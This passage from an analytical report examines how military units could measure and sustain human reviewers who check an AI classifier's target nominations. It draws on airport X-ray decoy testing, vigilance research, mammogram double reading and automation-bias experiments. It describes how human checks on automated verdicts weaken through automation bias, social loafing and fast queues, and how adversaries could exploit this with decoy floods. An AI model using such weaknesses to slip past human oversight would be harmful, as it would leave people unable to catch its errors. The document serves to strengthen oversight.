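True catch rates are invisible, so the researchers split each screener's events into two random halves and checked how well the scores on one half matched those on the other. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. To work out what would happen with more events, they used the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long has reliability

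$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}.$$

On average, 125 events gave a reliability of 0.7. Solving the formula for a reliability of 0.8 gives *k* = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.71, so reaching 0.8 takes about 1.71 × 125 = 214 events. The formula assumes that the test measures one stable skill with comparable items, which is only roughly true of random bomb images in random bags over six months. Even so, its predictions closely matched the results when the researchers varied the number of events directly.

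| Reliability | What it is good enough for | Events per screener, four-year average | First half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 125 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | The minimum for decisions about a person | 214 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Preferable for decisions about a person | 481 | 357 | 728 |

A screener saw about 345 fictional threats in an average half-year. That was plenty for a first indication of performance, but in the last half-year 82% of screeners saw too few for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and nobody saw enough for 0.9. An airport that used those scores to decide whom to retrain would sometimes have picked the wrong people.

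Rising scores made it harder to tell screeners apart. As the average catch rate rose towards and past 90%, chance contributed less to the scores, but the real differences between screeners shrank even faster because nearly everyone was close to the top.

Buser and colleagues could not establish why the scores rose. The screeners may have improved, the airport may have hired better ones, or the screeners may have learned to recognize the images. The two libraries hold about 250 objects each, or about 500 at most, so a screener who sees 345 fictional threats every six months will see each object more than once a year on average. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

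A targeting unit may not need to rank its reviewers. If it only wants the group's overall catch rate, it can pool their results. If they catch 80 of 100 planted decoys, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, provided the decoys are varied and no single reviewer dominates the sample.

### Whether the scores predict real catches

A reliable score could still reliably measure the wrong thing, such as a talent for spotting fake pictures. To check, Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these. After adjusting for the type of item, the checkpoint, the machine and the difficulty of the test, the researchers found that a TIP score one standard deviation higher went with 1.46 times the odds of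 catching the item. (The paper's text gives 1.48, but 1.46 fits the coefficient in its table.)

For a screener at the average of 79%, that would mean about 85%, while one standard deviation lower would mean about 72%. The difference is useful and is based on a large sample, with more than 1,000 TIP events for the average screener. The researchers cite an earlier comparison that found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

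The difficulty of the test affected detection far more than which screener took it. The odds of detecting the threat were about one eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest, a gap equivalent to a difference of more than five standard deviations in TIP score. The true effect may be smaller, because the airport's quality team reassessed the difficulty after it knew the result. Still, an opponent who hides things well can offset a great deal of reviewer skill.

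Scores on fictional threats were also higher than scores on real ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to find 90% of real threats. The scores are better for comparing screeners or years than for estimating how many real threats get through.

The TIP system did not record false alarms properly. It counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those rejections were not false alarms, because the bags contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. A screener who is suspicious of everything would do well on both TIP and covert tests, so some of the link between the two may reflect suspicion instead of skill.

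### Threats that look pasted in

Screeners sometimes recognise a fictional threat because the picture looks wrong. In the 2022 study of realism, 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from their airport. They judged that in 24% of the images the threat passed through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, or sat at an odd angle, such as a bomb tilted at 45 degrees among things lying flat, or both.

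The same research group then measured how much these flaws help screeners find the threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the 600 images to 83 other screeners, sometimes with the threat and sometimes without it. Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find, presumably because a screener has to spot the threat before seeing that its position is impossible. Threats at odd angles, which appeared in about one image in six, were easier to find because an odd angle catches the eye early. The researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without the odd angles.

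The flaws inflate the scores by only about one percentage point. Unrealistic hiding places inflate them more. TIP puts threats into random bags, including nearly empty trays, while a terrorist would choose a cluttered bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. In the 2022 study, screeners rated 26% of the images as unrealistic, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

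### What a targeting version needs

A military could inject test targets into a review queue in much the same way, but it could not simply copy the airports' system.

The library could include only fakes that the unit's own classifier marks as targets, since reviewers never see the others. Engineers could set up decoys on a training ground, film them with the drones and at the heights used in operations, and keep only the clips in which the classifier marks the decoy as a target. They would have to run the clips through the classifier again after each software update, because the new version may no longer mark some of the decoys.

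Filming whole scenes also avoids the pasted-in look. Some airports do something similar for checked baggage, using TIP to show a complete stored image of a bag with a bomb inside. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that staff can check such images for flaws beforehand, but that the images work only where screeners cannot see that the real bag is different. Target reviewers usually meet this condition because they are far from the scene. However, a careful reviewer will ask for earlier footage or a thermal image. If the test item has none, the reviewer will recognise the test, and the unit will find it harder to measure its most careful reviewers. Each fictional launcher therefore needs a small file of matching evidence, so it costs much more to make than an X-ray of a gun.

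The unit also needs to inject genuine targets to measure false rejections, which was not possible with the airport data. It can't use refusals of live nominations for this, because often nobody knows which refusals were right. Also, if every injected item were a decoy, a reviewer who recognised an injection would know to refuse it. Injecting equal numbers of decoys and genuine launchers prevents this. The unit could then run Cormier and Fobes's check by testing whether reviewers refuse injected genuine targets more often than they refuse live nominations.

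Replacing 10% of the library a year would probably be too slow in a war where the opponent keeps changing decoys. Ideally, no reviewer would see the same item twice. But replacing the easy items makes the test harder, so scores can fall even if the reviewers have not got worse. To track its catch rate over time, a unit should keep some items unchanged and show them only to reviewers who have not seen them.

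Feedback on planted threats needs more care in targeting than at an airport. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever encounter fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that no fictional threat is present. In targeting, the same habit could kill someone, because a reviewer who refuses a suspicious launcher and is then told it was not a test may conclude that the launcher is real and approve it after all. The safest design would give feedback only on test items, and only after the decision is final.

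The largest difference between airport screening and target review is what happens after a mistake. If a screener misses a fictional bomb, the passenger collects the bag, but if a reviewer approves a fictional launcher, the weapons software has an order to strike a place on a map. Labelling test items and telling the software to ignore them is not enough, because labels get lost. It would be better for the software to accept only nominations that carry proof of coming from a live sensor. It would then reject every test item, along with any real nomination that had lost its proof.

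The barrier would have to work in every operating mode, including automatic modes like the one Patriot was in when it shot down the F/A-18. The unit would also have to keep fictional targets off the maps that other units use, since another unit might attack a target that isn't real.

### The cost in time

Suppose a unit adds three decoys and three genuine targets to every 100 live nominations, and each review takes two minutes. The additions take reviewers 12 extra minutes per 100 nominations, or 6% more work. Building the library takes much longer, but other people do that in advance.

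Reviewers may also slow down on live nominations. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, students spent about 8% longer on displays without a target when the block included planted targets. Chen and Howe's students slowed from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds in one experiment but did not slow down in the other. The unit may want some of this extra time, if reviewers spend it looking harder.

A unit can learn how many decoys its reviewers approve on busy days only if it tests them on those days. A commander under pressure will be tempted to switch the tests off, and sometimes that will be right, for example when a missile may be on its way.

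### Deceptions that are not in the library

The main objection to injected test targets is the same as for training: they cover only deceptions somebody already knows about.

Becker and colleagues found direct support for this in their second experiment, in which students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from Wolfe's 2007 experiments, in which showing people one tool often helped them find a rare tool, but showing them a water bottle often did not help them find a rare gun. By the same logic, a library of inflatable launchers might make reviewers better at spotting inflatables without helping them spot a painted pattern that fools the classifier.

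This is a strong objection to relying on planted targets to improve detection, but a weaker one to using them to measure it. If reviewers approve 40% of the decoys they have trained on, there is little reason to expect them to do better with unfamiliar ones. The score on known deceptions is best read as a rough upper limit on detection of new ones, so a low score suggests poor detection whatever the opponent tries next.

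Planted threats do not have to match real ones exactly, either. Becker and colleagues note that Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets used different guns and knives from the ordinary trials, and detection still improved. At the airport, screeners' TIP scores predicted how well they caught real objects that testers had hidden. But those objects were also guns, bombs and knives, and nobody tested whether a high score predicts success against a new kind of weapon.

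A unit could check whether reviewers can catch unfamiliar deceptions by holding some types back. A separate team would design new types, and the unit would score each reviewer's first encounter with them apart from the familiar ones. If reviewers catch 85% of familiar decoys and 50% of new ones, much of the 85% comes from recognising old tricks. Using new deceptions would make the test more like a red-team exercise, which can also try deceptions on the whole system. The unit would also need to guard its library of deceptions, because an opponent who obtained it would know which tricks the reviewers had not practised.

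*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* and Langer and colleagues propose scoring for oversight of AI in general. That scoring also depends on knowing the right answers, which planted errors would supply. No military appears to have publicly reported inserting fictional nominations into a live targeting queue.

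## The 20-minute limit on X-ray screening: workload caps and minimum review time

Planted threats can also show when in a session a reviewer's catch rate falls. Researchers have used TIP scores this way to test a rule at European airports. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They then rest or do another job at the checkpoint for at least 10 minutes. The rule applies only while images arrive without interruption. An earlier amendment used the same wording (European Commission, 2013).

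American screeners work to a 30-minute limit, with about an hour between sessions. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), of Sandia National Laboratories, write in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* that the origin of this limit is unclear, though people often cite research on vigilance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, trace the European limit to vigilance research too, but their only source for this is an airport security expert. They say the limit did not come from research on X-ray screening.

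A targeting unit could easily copy either rule. But if reviewers miss decoys because nominations arrive too fast, rather than because they have been reviewing for too long, limiting how long they work at a stretch would address the wrong problem.

### Radar watches and the clock test

In 1944 a brief Royal Air Force report found that radar operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after 45, as Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then reproduced this decline in a laboratory, where observers spent two hours watching a clock hand move in steps and reporting the occasional double step. They started missing more double steps after 10 to 15 minutes, and performance levelled off at its lowest after about half an hour. Mackworth recommended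 watches of no more than 30 minutes.

He also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review by Klein and Feltmate (2025). Urging observers to pay attention had no effect.

Psychologists have since proposed many explanations for this vigilance decrement. Three of them make different predictions about screeners:

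| Explanation | What happens over time | When it should be worst |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | Concentrating uses up a limited supply of attention, so people miss more and respond more slowly | When items arrive quickly |
| Understimulation | Monotony lets attention lapse, so people miss targets altogether | When there is little to do |
| Saving effort | People speed up and report fewer targets, so both catches and false alarms fall | When items arrive quickly |

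Researchers also disagree about whether observers lose sensitivity or only adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they become more reluctant to report a target. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963 and describe several reversals since. Most early studies found a stricter criterion. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. More recently, critics have pointed out that observers in these experiments raise almost no false alarms. When the false alarm rate is already near zero, it can barely fall further, so a stricter criterion can look like lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that sensitivity probably does fall in some tasks, and that no single explanation will cover all tasks.

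How long the evidence stays on the screen may matter more for target review. Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, and Speed and colleagues note that no signal in the 1995 analysis lasted longer than 1.5 seconds. Anyone who looked away during such a signal missed it, but a gun in an X-ray image is still there when the screener looks back. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view.

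Target reviewers may do both kinds of work. Watching live drone video for the moment when soldiers inflate a launcher is much like the task Mackworth's observers did, so a 30-minute limit seems sensible for it. Judging stored clips from a queue is closer to baggage screening.

### Screeners who worked for an hour

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested the European rule in a simulation (*Why stop after 20 minutes?*, 2020). According to Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), 71 professional screeners each screened for 60 minutes twice, once with a threat in half the images and once with a threat in one image in eight. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through.

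Neither group got worse. Breaks made no difference to detection, although screeners who worked without them reported more distress. When threats were rarer, screeners became more reluctant to report one after the first 20 minutes, and their reluctance then held steady. This looks more like people adjusting to how rare the threats were than like fatigue. However, missing a bomb in a simulation harms no one, and one threat in eight bags is far more than screeners see at an airport.

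Meuter and Lacherez (2016) had data from real work. They used TIP scores from an airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes, and time at the screen had no overall effect. When screeners judged fewer than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate held steady. Above that pace it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, according to Buser and colleagues' 2023 paper, so the share of fictional threats that screeners missed more than doubled. (Buser's thesis gives the fall as only 2 percentage points, which would match the figure at 20 minutes.)

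For their own field study, Buser and colleagues got permission from the national aviation authorities to suspend the 20-minute rule at one airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20. Together the two groups judged 436,512 images in a room away from the noise of the checkpoint. Their average catch rates were almost identical, at 85.5% for the long sessions and 85.7% for the short ones.

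Within the long sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when task load was high. In the researchers' model, the odds of a catch at average load fell by about 7% for each standard deviation of extra time, which could easily be chance. At a load one standard deviation above average, they fell by about 19%.

Screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on. Depleted attention should have made them slower, and understimulation should have done the most harm when they had little to do. The results best fit the third explanation, that people save effort by hurrying and objecting less often.

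This study has two limitations. Screeners in the long-session group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about people who must stay for the full hour. It also did not set the task load but measured it as the number of images a screener had judged per minute, which rises when a screener hurries. Some of the link between high load and missed threats may therefore reflect hasty screeners rather than a fast queue, in which case slowing the queue would help less than the results suggest.

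The effect was also small. Differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in catches, while time, task load and the other measured conditions together explained 1.8%. Screeners viewed only 15% of images under high load, so preventing high load would hardly have changed the airport's overall catch rate, and choosing better screeners might have raised it more.

Screeners in the long-session group said that the work became difficult after 39 minutes on average, and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. Sandia had about 200 American screeners search images for two hours without a break. The results might help to settle the matter, but they are not public; Speed, Silva and colleagues (2019) said in a presentation, also titled *Determining the Optimal Time on X-Ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, that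 they could not share them.

### A million mammograms

Breast screening in England provides a larger test of fatigue in real inspection work. Two people read each woman's mammograms, in batches with a median size of 35 women. If readers get worse towards the end of a batch, two readers working in the same order will both be at their worst for the same women. Reversing the order for one of them should then catch more cancers, since at least one reader would be fresh for each woman.

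*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women, of having the two readers work in opposite orders. The order made no difference to detection. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. In most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that prevented this.

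The trial also showed that individual readers were as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case of a batch as in the first, but their rate of recalling women for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so fatigue might have set in later. To check, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues re-examined the trial's records in 2024 and followed readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most readers that meant over two hours of work. Cancer detection did not fall. The recall rate dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, which meant fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

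Norwegian readers did slightly worse. In records of 610,104 women, the number of cancers detected fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became more reluctant to recall women, but that English readers missed fewer cancers as a result. A reader who starts by recalling women with very faint signs of cancer can drop the most doubtful cases and miss almost no cancers, but one who starts with a stricter standard will miss some.

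Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues found the same drift in 695 people who searched simulated baggage images (*Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*). As the experiments went on, people answered faster and became more likely to say there was no target.

In most of these tasks, people drifted towards the answer that lets the item pass. The exception was the 2020 simulation in which half the images contained a threat, where screeners became readier to report one. For a target reviewer, letting the item pass means approving the strike. The drift would do less harm if the reviewer began the session by questioning every slightly odd launcher than if they questioned only obvious balloons.

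### Limiting time or limiting pace

The airport evidence favours limiting pace. Long sessions did little or no harm at a moderate pace, and catch rates fell over time only when the pace was fast. The mammogram readers fit this pattern, since they controlled their own pace and chose when to rest.

A time limit is still useful when nobody can control the pace. In Meuter and Lacherez's busy sessions, replacing screeners after 20 minutes instead of 30 would have avoided the fall from 92% to 87%. A targeting unit could combine the two limits by letting reviewers work for 40 minutes when the queue is slow and relieving them after 20 when it is fast. The European rule already makes a small allowance for pace, because it does not apply when the flow of images is interrupted.

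Shift length needs a separate limit. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists on shifts of more than 10 hours. Major errors appeared in 2% of their reports from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major errors. Patriot crews can work for 12 to 24 hours, and a ten-minute break from the screen will not remove the fatigue of a shift that long.

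### Minimum review time

Another way to limit pace is to set a minimum time for each review, for example by having the software lock the approve button for the first 60 seconds. This might help, since busy screeners hurry and miss more.

But haste seems to be only part of the reason people miss rare things. In 2007, Wolfe's group tried making people respond more slowly, but detection did not improve. *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, by the security writer Schneier, reproduces the abstract of a related baggage experiment in which 98% of the bags contained a target. People became too ready to say that a target was present, although they did not answer "present" any faster than usual.

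A target reviewer whose nominations are nearly all real launchers is in a very similar situation, and the corresponding mistake is to approve an inflatable decoy. If people make that mistake even when they aren't hurrying, a minimum review time will not prevent it.

A model of visual search that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use helps to explain why. In this model, one threshold determines how long a person searches before giving up, and another determines how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. A timer can affect the first threshold but not the second. It may not even affect the first, because a reviewer can spend the extra seconds waiting for the button to unlock.

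The mammogram data also suggest that readers can work faster without being less careful. English readers cut their time per case by a quarter without missing more cancers. In Norway, detection fell slightly, but faster reading accounted for only an estimated 17% of the fall.

None of these people were shown a machine's verdict, so the results are less certain to apply to reviewers who have already seen a yellow box. But a timer probably does little against automation bias either, because another minute with the same picture adds no information. The extra time is useful only if the reviewer spends it looking for new evidence, such as tracks or soldiers with a pump in earlier footage.

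It would therefore make more sense to require the check itself. The software could keep the approve button locked until the reviewer has opened the earlier footage and recorded what it shows. Reviewers may learn to click through this too, but unlike a 60-second timer, it produces notes that a supervisor can compare with the footage.

One clear benefit of a minimum review time is that it protects reviewers from commanders who would rush them. Some reviews in recent wars reportedly lasted only seconds. An approval after five seconds is good evidence that nobody looked at earlier footage, and a minimum time rules out such approvals. It also forces the unit to provide enough reviewers.

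### How many reviewers a limit requires

The number of reviewers a unit needs on duty is

$$\text{reviewers needed} = \frac{\text{arrivals per minute} \times \text{minutes per review}}{\text{usable share of a shift}}$$

The usable share is the fraction of a shift that a reviewer spends judging nominations. It is two thirds when reviewers work 20 minutes and then take 10 off, and four fifths when they work 40 minutes and then take 10 off.

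Suppose two nominations arrive every minute:

| Time per review | 20 minutes on, 10 off | 40 minutes on, 10 off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 6 reviewers | 5 reviewers |
| 3 minutes | 9 reviewers | 8 reviewers (7.5 rounded up) |

Moving from the longer sessions to the European pattern requires one more reviewer. Adding a minute to each review requires three more and delays every strike by a minute. A session limit need not delay strikes if the unit has enough people to take over. Reviewers can also do other work during their 10 minutes off, as airport screeners do.

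Adding three reviewers would be justified if reviewers used the extra minute for a check that caught many more decoys, but not if they just waited for the timer to run out.

### Surges, long shifts and danger

The formula uses averages, but nominations will not arrive evenly. In the unit with six reviewers, two minutes per review and the European pattern of breaks, four reviewers are at their screens at any moment, and together they clear two nominations a minute. If an opponent sets out decoys across a whole sector and nominations rise to eight a minute for a quarter of an hour, 90 will be waiting by the end. When arrivals return to two a minute, the reviewers can only keep up with the new ones, so the queue stays at 90.

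If the unit cancelled all breaks, six reviewers would clear the queue in an hour and a half, but they would be working at full pace without a pause, and catch rates at the airports fell under those conditions. If the four reviewers spent 30 seconds on each nomination instead of two minutes, no queue would form. Nobody would need to order this, since screeners speed up on their own under pressure. An opponent can therefore gain by sending many cheap decoys at once, even if reviewers would catch each one given enough time.

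Spare reviewers on call would help. The unit also needs to decide in advance what happens to nominations that nobody has time to review. The safest rule is to hold them in a queue, review the most urgent first, and let them expire if they wait too long. Some real launchers will escape as a result. A crew that may be under missile attack can't wait, so it needs a different procedure.

The airport threshold of 5.4 images a minute will not apply to targeting. Screeners in the field study averaged less than four seconds an image, while properly examining a suspected launcher may take minutes. A unit would have to find its own threshold by planting decoys among the nominations and measuring how many reviewers catch at different paces. To have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a 94% catch rate from an 87% one, it would need about 270 decoys at each pace. At three decoys per 100 nominations,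 that means reviewing 9,000 nominations, or roughly three days of round-the-clock work at two a minute.

Test targets may also have helped airport screeners perform better than reviewers in a targeting unit would. TIP gives screeners immediate feedback, which was one of the things that kept Mackworth's observers from getting worse. Without feedback, reviewers' performance might decline sooner.

The effects of danger are harder to allow for. The screeners and mammogram readers worked in safe rooms, and many could rest when they chose. Reviewers near the front may be short of sleep and under attack, with a commander waiting for an answer, so it would be unwise to assume that they can manage 40 minutes just because airport screeners can.

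## Second reviewers: paired monitors and double reading of mammograms

Having two people judge every nomination might catch decoys that one tired or hurried reviewer would approve. Most breast screening programmes in Europe have two people read every mammogram. But in several laboratory experiments where two people monitored a machine, the pair did no better than one person alone.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

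Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of the decoys. If their misses are independent, both will miss a share *m*². Cymek, Jahn and Manzey explain in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that engineers reason the same way about backup components, where two that each fail one time in ten will fail together one time in a hundred. They warn, though, that people are rarely as independent as components.

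Reviewers tend to miss the same items. The correlation *r* measures how strongly: at 0 one reviewer's misses say nothing about the other's, and at 1 both miss exactly the same decoys. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

The second term is the covariance of the two reviewers' misses, the amount by which joint misses exceed what chance would produce. If each reviewer misses 20% of decoys, both miss 4% when *r* is 0 and 12% when *r* is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes half the benefit that an independent second reviewer would provide.

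Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. If four fifths of the decoys are crude and each reviewer misses 5% of those, while the other fifth are excellent and each reviewer misses 80% of those, then each reviewer misses 20% overall. Even if the reviewers' errors on any particular decoy are independent, the two reviewers miss the same 13% of all decoys on average (*r* = 0.56), and nearly all of the decoys they both miss are excellent ones.

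Experiments on visual search show the same difference between random lapses and targets that are hard to see. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) had people look for a T among Ls and showed them every display twice. When the letters were clear, people missed the same T both times about as often as chance would predict. In a related experiment, *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people searched some displays that contained two Ts. They made a mistake on both viewings of 4.8% of these displays when both Ts had high contrast, and of 17.8% when one T was faint.

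Here the same people looked twice, and two different people might share fewer blind spots. Still, a second look helps much more with lapses than with decoys that are hard to recognise. An opponent who builds better decoys can therefore raise both *m* and *r*.

The rarity of targets may also lead two people to make the same mistakes. Chen and Howe point out that in Wolfe's 2007 experiments, two searchers together missed no fewer rare targets than the better of the two did alone.

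Two reviewers also have two chances to refuse a genuine target. If each wrongly refuses 10% of genuine launchers and either can stop a strike, together they refuse 19% when their errors are independent and 14.5% when *r* is 0.5. Part of the pair's higher catch rate therefore comes from refusing more targets overall, whether genuine or not.

The bell-curve model of signal detection gives a rough estimate of how large that part is. When *r* is 0.5, the pair catches 88% of decoys and refuses 14.5% of genuine launchers. A single reviewer could also catch 88% by becoming more suspicious, but would then refuse about 17% of genuine launchers, so the second person improves the trade-off only slightly. The second person helps much more when the errors are independent. The pair then catches 96% of decoys and refuses about 19% of genuine launchers, while a single reviewer would have to refuse about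 35% to catch as many decoys.

### Pairs that did no better than one person

Skitka and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation bias and errors* that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice from an automated aid and to miss problems that the aid did not announce. In the experiment, which Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail, 48 students working alone and 48 pairs did a simulated flying task. The aid gave a wrong instruction six times and failed to announce six events that needed a response. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always correct. On average they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and having a partner made no significant difference to either number.

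The two people in each pair were far from independent, though. They shared a screen, only the "pilot" could press the response buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had to solve multiplication problems. The result applies most directly to a targeting cell in which a second analyst glances at the first one's screen between other tasks.

The experiment also compared three kinds of training:

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
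|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make two specific kinds of error with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the third kind clearly helped, though none of the three reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Displaying "Verify" next to each instruction also had no effect. The third kind's benefit is more encouraging for targeting than the Berlin experiment, where practice with missed alarms did not make people less likely to follow wrong diagnoses. But the best-trained group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

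Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people a set of control-room tasks, one of which was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw readings. Half worked alone. The others learned that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count. People working alone fully checked 112 of 144 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. If each partner had checked as many as the people working alone, and had picked diagnoses independently, the pair would have covered about 137.

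Psychologists call this *social loafing*: people make less effort on a shared task than on one they do alone. The effect also seemed to grow with time, as people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on and people with a partner checked slightly less.

The automated system never failed in that experiment, so nobody had an error to find. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two more experiments in which it did fail. Paired monitors who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two together did no better than one person. When paired monitors expected feedback on their individual performance, they did about as well as people working alone, so the pair had an advantage over one person. They were to get this feedback only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to improve their monitoring.

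A drop of this size could easily cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Someone who catches 80% of decoys when working alone would catch 60% after a 25% drop. If two such people's misses were independent, 16% of decoys would get past both of them, slightly less than the 20% that one person working alone would miss. But if their misses had a correlation of more than about 0.17, the pair would do worse than the one person.

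### Checking after a machine

Someone who reviews a machine's nominations is already a second checker, since the classifier has checked first. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) reports an experiment on second checking in which 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. Others believed that a robot had inspected the boards before them, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The marks were complete for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five defects had no mark. Students who thought they were working with the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

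To see any part of a picture clearly, students had to move a small window over it with the mouse. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture and took about the same time, so the robot's partners were not obviously skimping. The researchers suspect that they looked at the defects without properly taking them in. If so, a record that an analyst opened the earlier footage does not prove that the analyst examined it, which is another reason to require a written note.

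The prevalence effect could explain this result instead of social loafing. Students working alone had 96 defects to find over the session, while the robot's partners had only five unmarked ones, all near the end. The two explanations call for different remedies, since individual feedback should reduce loafing and planting errors should make them less rare. The sample was also small, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

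Something similar happens when the first checker is a person. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers saw that the first rarely made mistakes, they checked less and less and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. An excellent first reviewer may therefore make the second one less useful.

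### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening finds more cancers when a second reader checks each mammogram. Practice differs between countries, mainly in whether the second reader can see the first one's verdict and in what happens when the two disagree.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's verdict, and the programme recalled a woman if either wanted to. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, an increase of 13%, but also recalled 530 more healthy women, which raised false alarms by 23%. The second readers' additional recalls included 6.5 false alarms for every cancer, compared with about 3.8 for the first readers' recalls.

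The same figures allow a rough estimate of *r*. Doctors diagnosed 162 cancers between that screening and the next, and six more came to light because the staff who took the mammograms had noticed something. If all of these had been there to find, each radiologist would have missed about 29% of cancers and both would have missed 19%, which gives an *r* of 0.54. But many of the 162 may have been invisible or absent at the time of the screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of such cancers. Counting only that share of them, *r* comes out between about 0.2 and 0.3. (Both calculations assume that the second readers were as good as the first.)

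The higher figure is probably the better guide for targeting. Striking a flawless decoy is a mistake even if no one could have recognised it, so the calculation should include flawless decoys, and both reviewers will miss all of them.

Coolen and colleagues also caution that the radiologists might have read differently without a second reader. If the first readers relaxed because a colleague would look too, part of the 13% only made up for cancers they would have found when reading alone.

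### What to do when reviewers disagree

When two readers disagree about a mammogram, English screening programmes send the case to arbitration. In some centres a third reader decides, and in most a group of two or more readers discusses the case. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1,119,191 women from the English trial that had tested reading order. When the second reader could not see the first reader's verdict, the two disagreed about 3.6% of women. The final decisions caught 9% more cancers than the first readers had, with 22% fewer recalls. Some of the reduction in recalls came from centres that also discussed women whom both readers wanted to recall.

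This invented example compares the rules for targeting. Of 100 nominations, 10 are decoys and 90 are genuine. Each reviewer misses 20% of the decoys and wrongly refuses 10% of the genuine targets, and *r* is the same for both kinds of error.

| Rule | Decoys approved, *r* = 0 | Decoys approved, *r* = 0.5 | Genuine targets refused, *r* = 0 | Genuine targets refused, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
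| One reviewer decides | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Either of two can refuse | 0.4 | 1.2 | 17.1 | 13.1 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

Arbitration improves on a single reviewer in both respects, as it did in England. But it approves more decoys than a rule that lets either reviewer refuse a target, because the third reviewer sometimes overrules a reviewer who correctly refused. The example also assumes that the third reviewer is as accurate on disputed cases as on ordinary ones. Disputed cases are probably harder, which would make arbitration less accurate than the example suggests.

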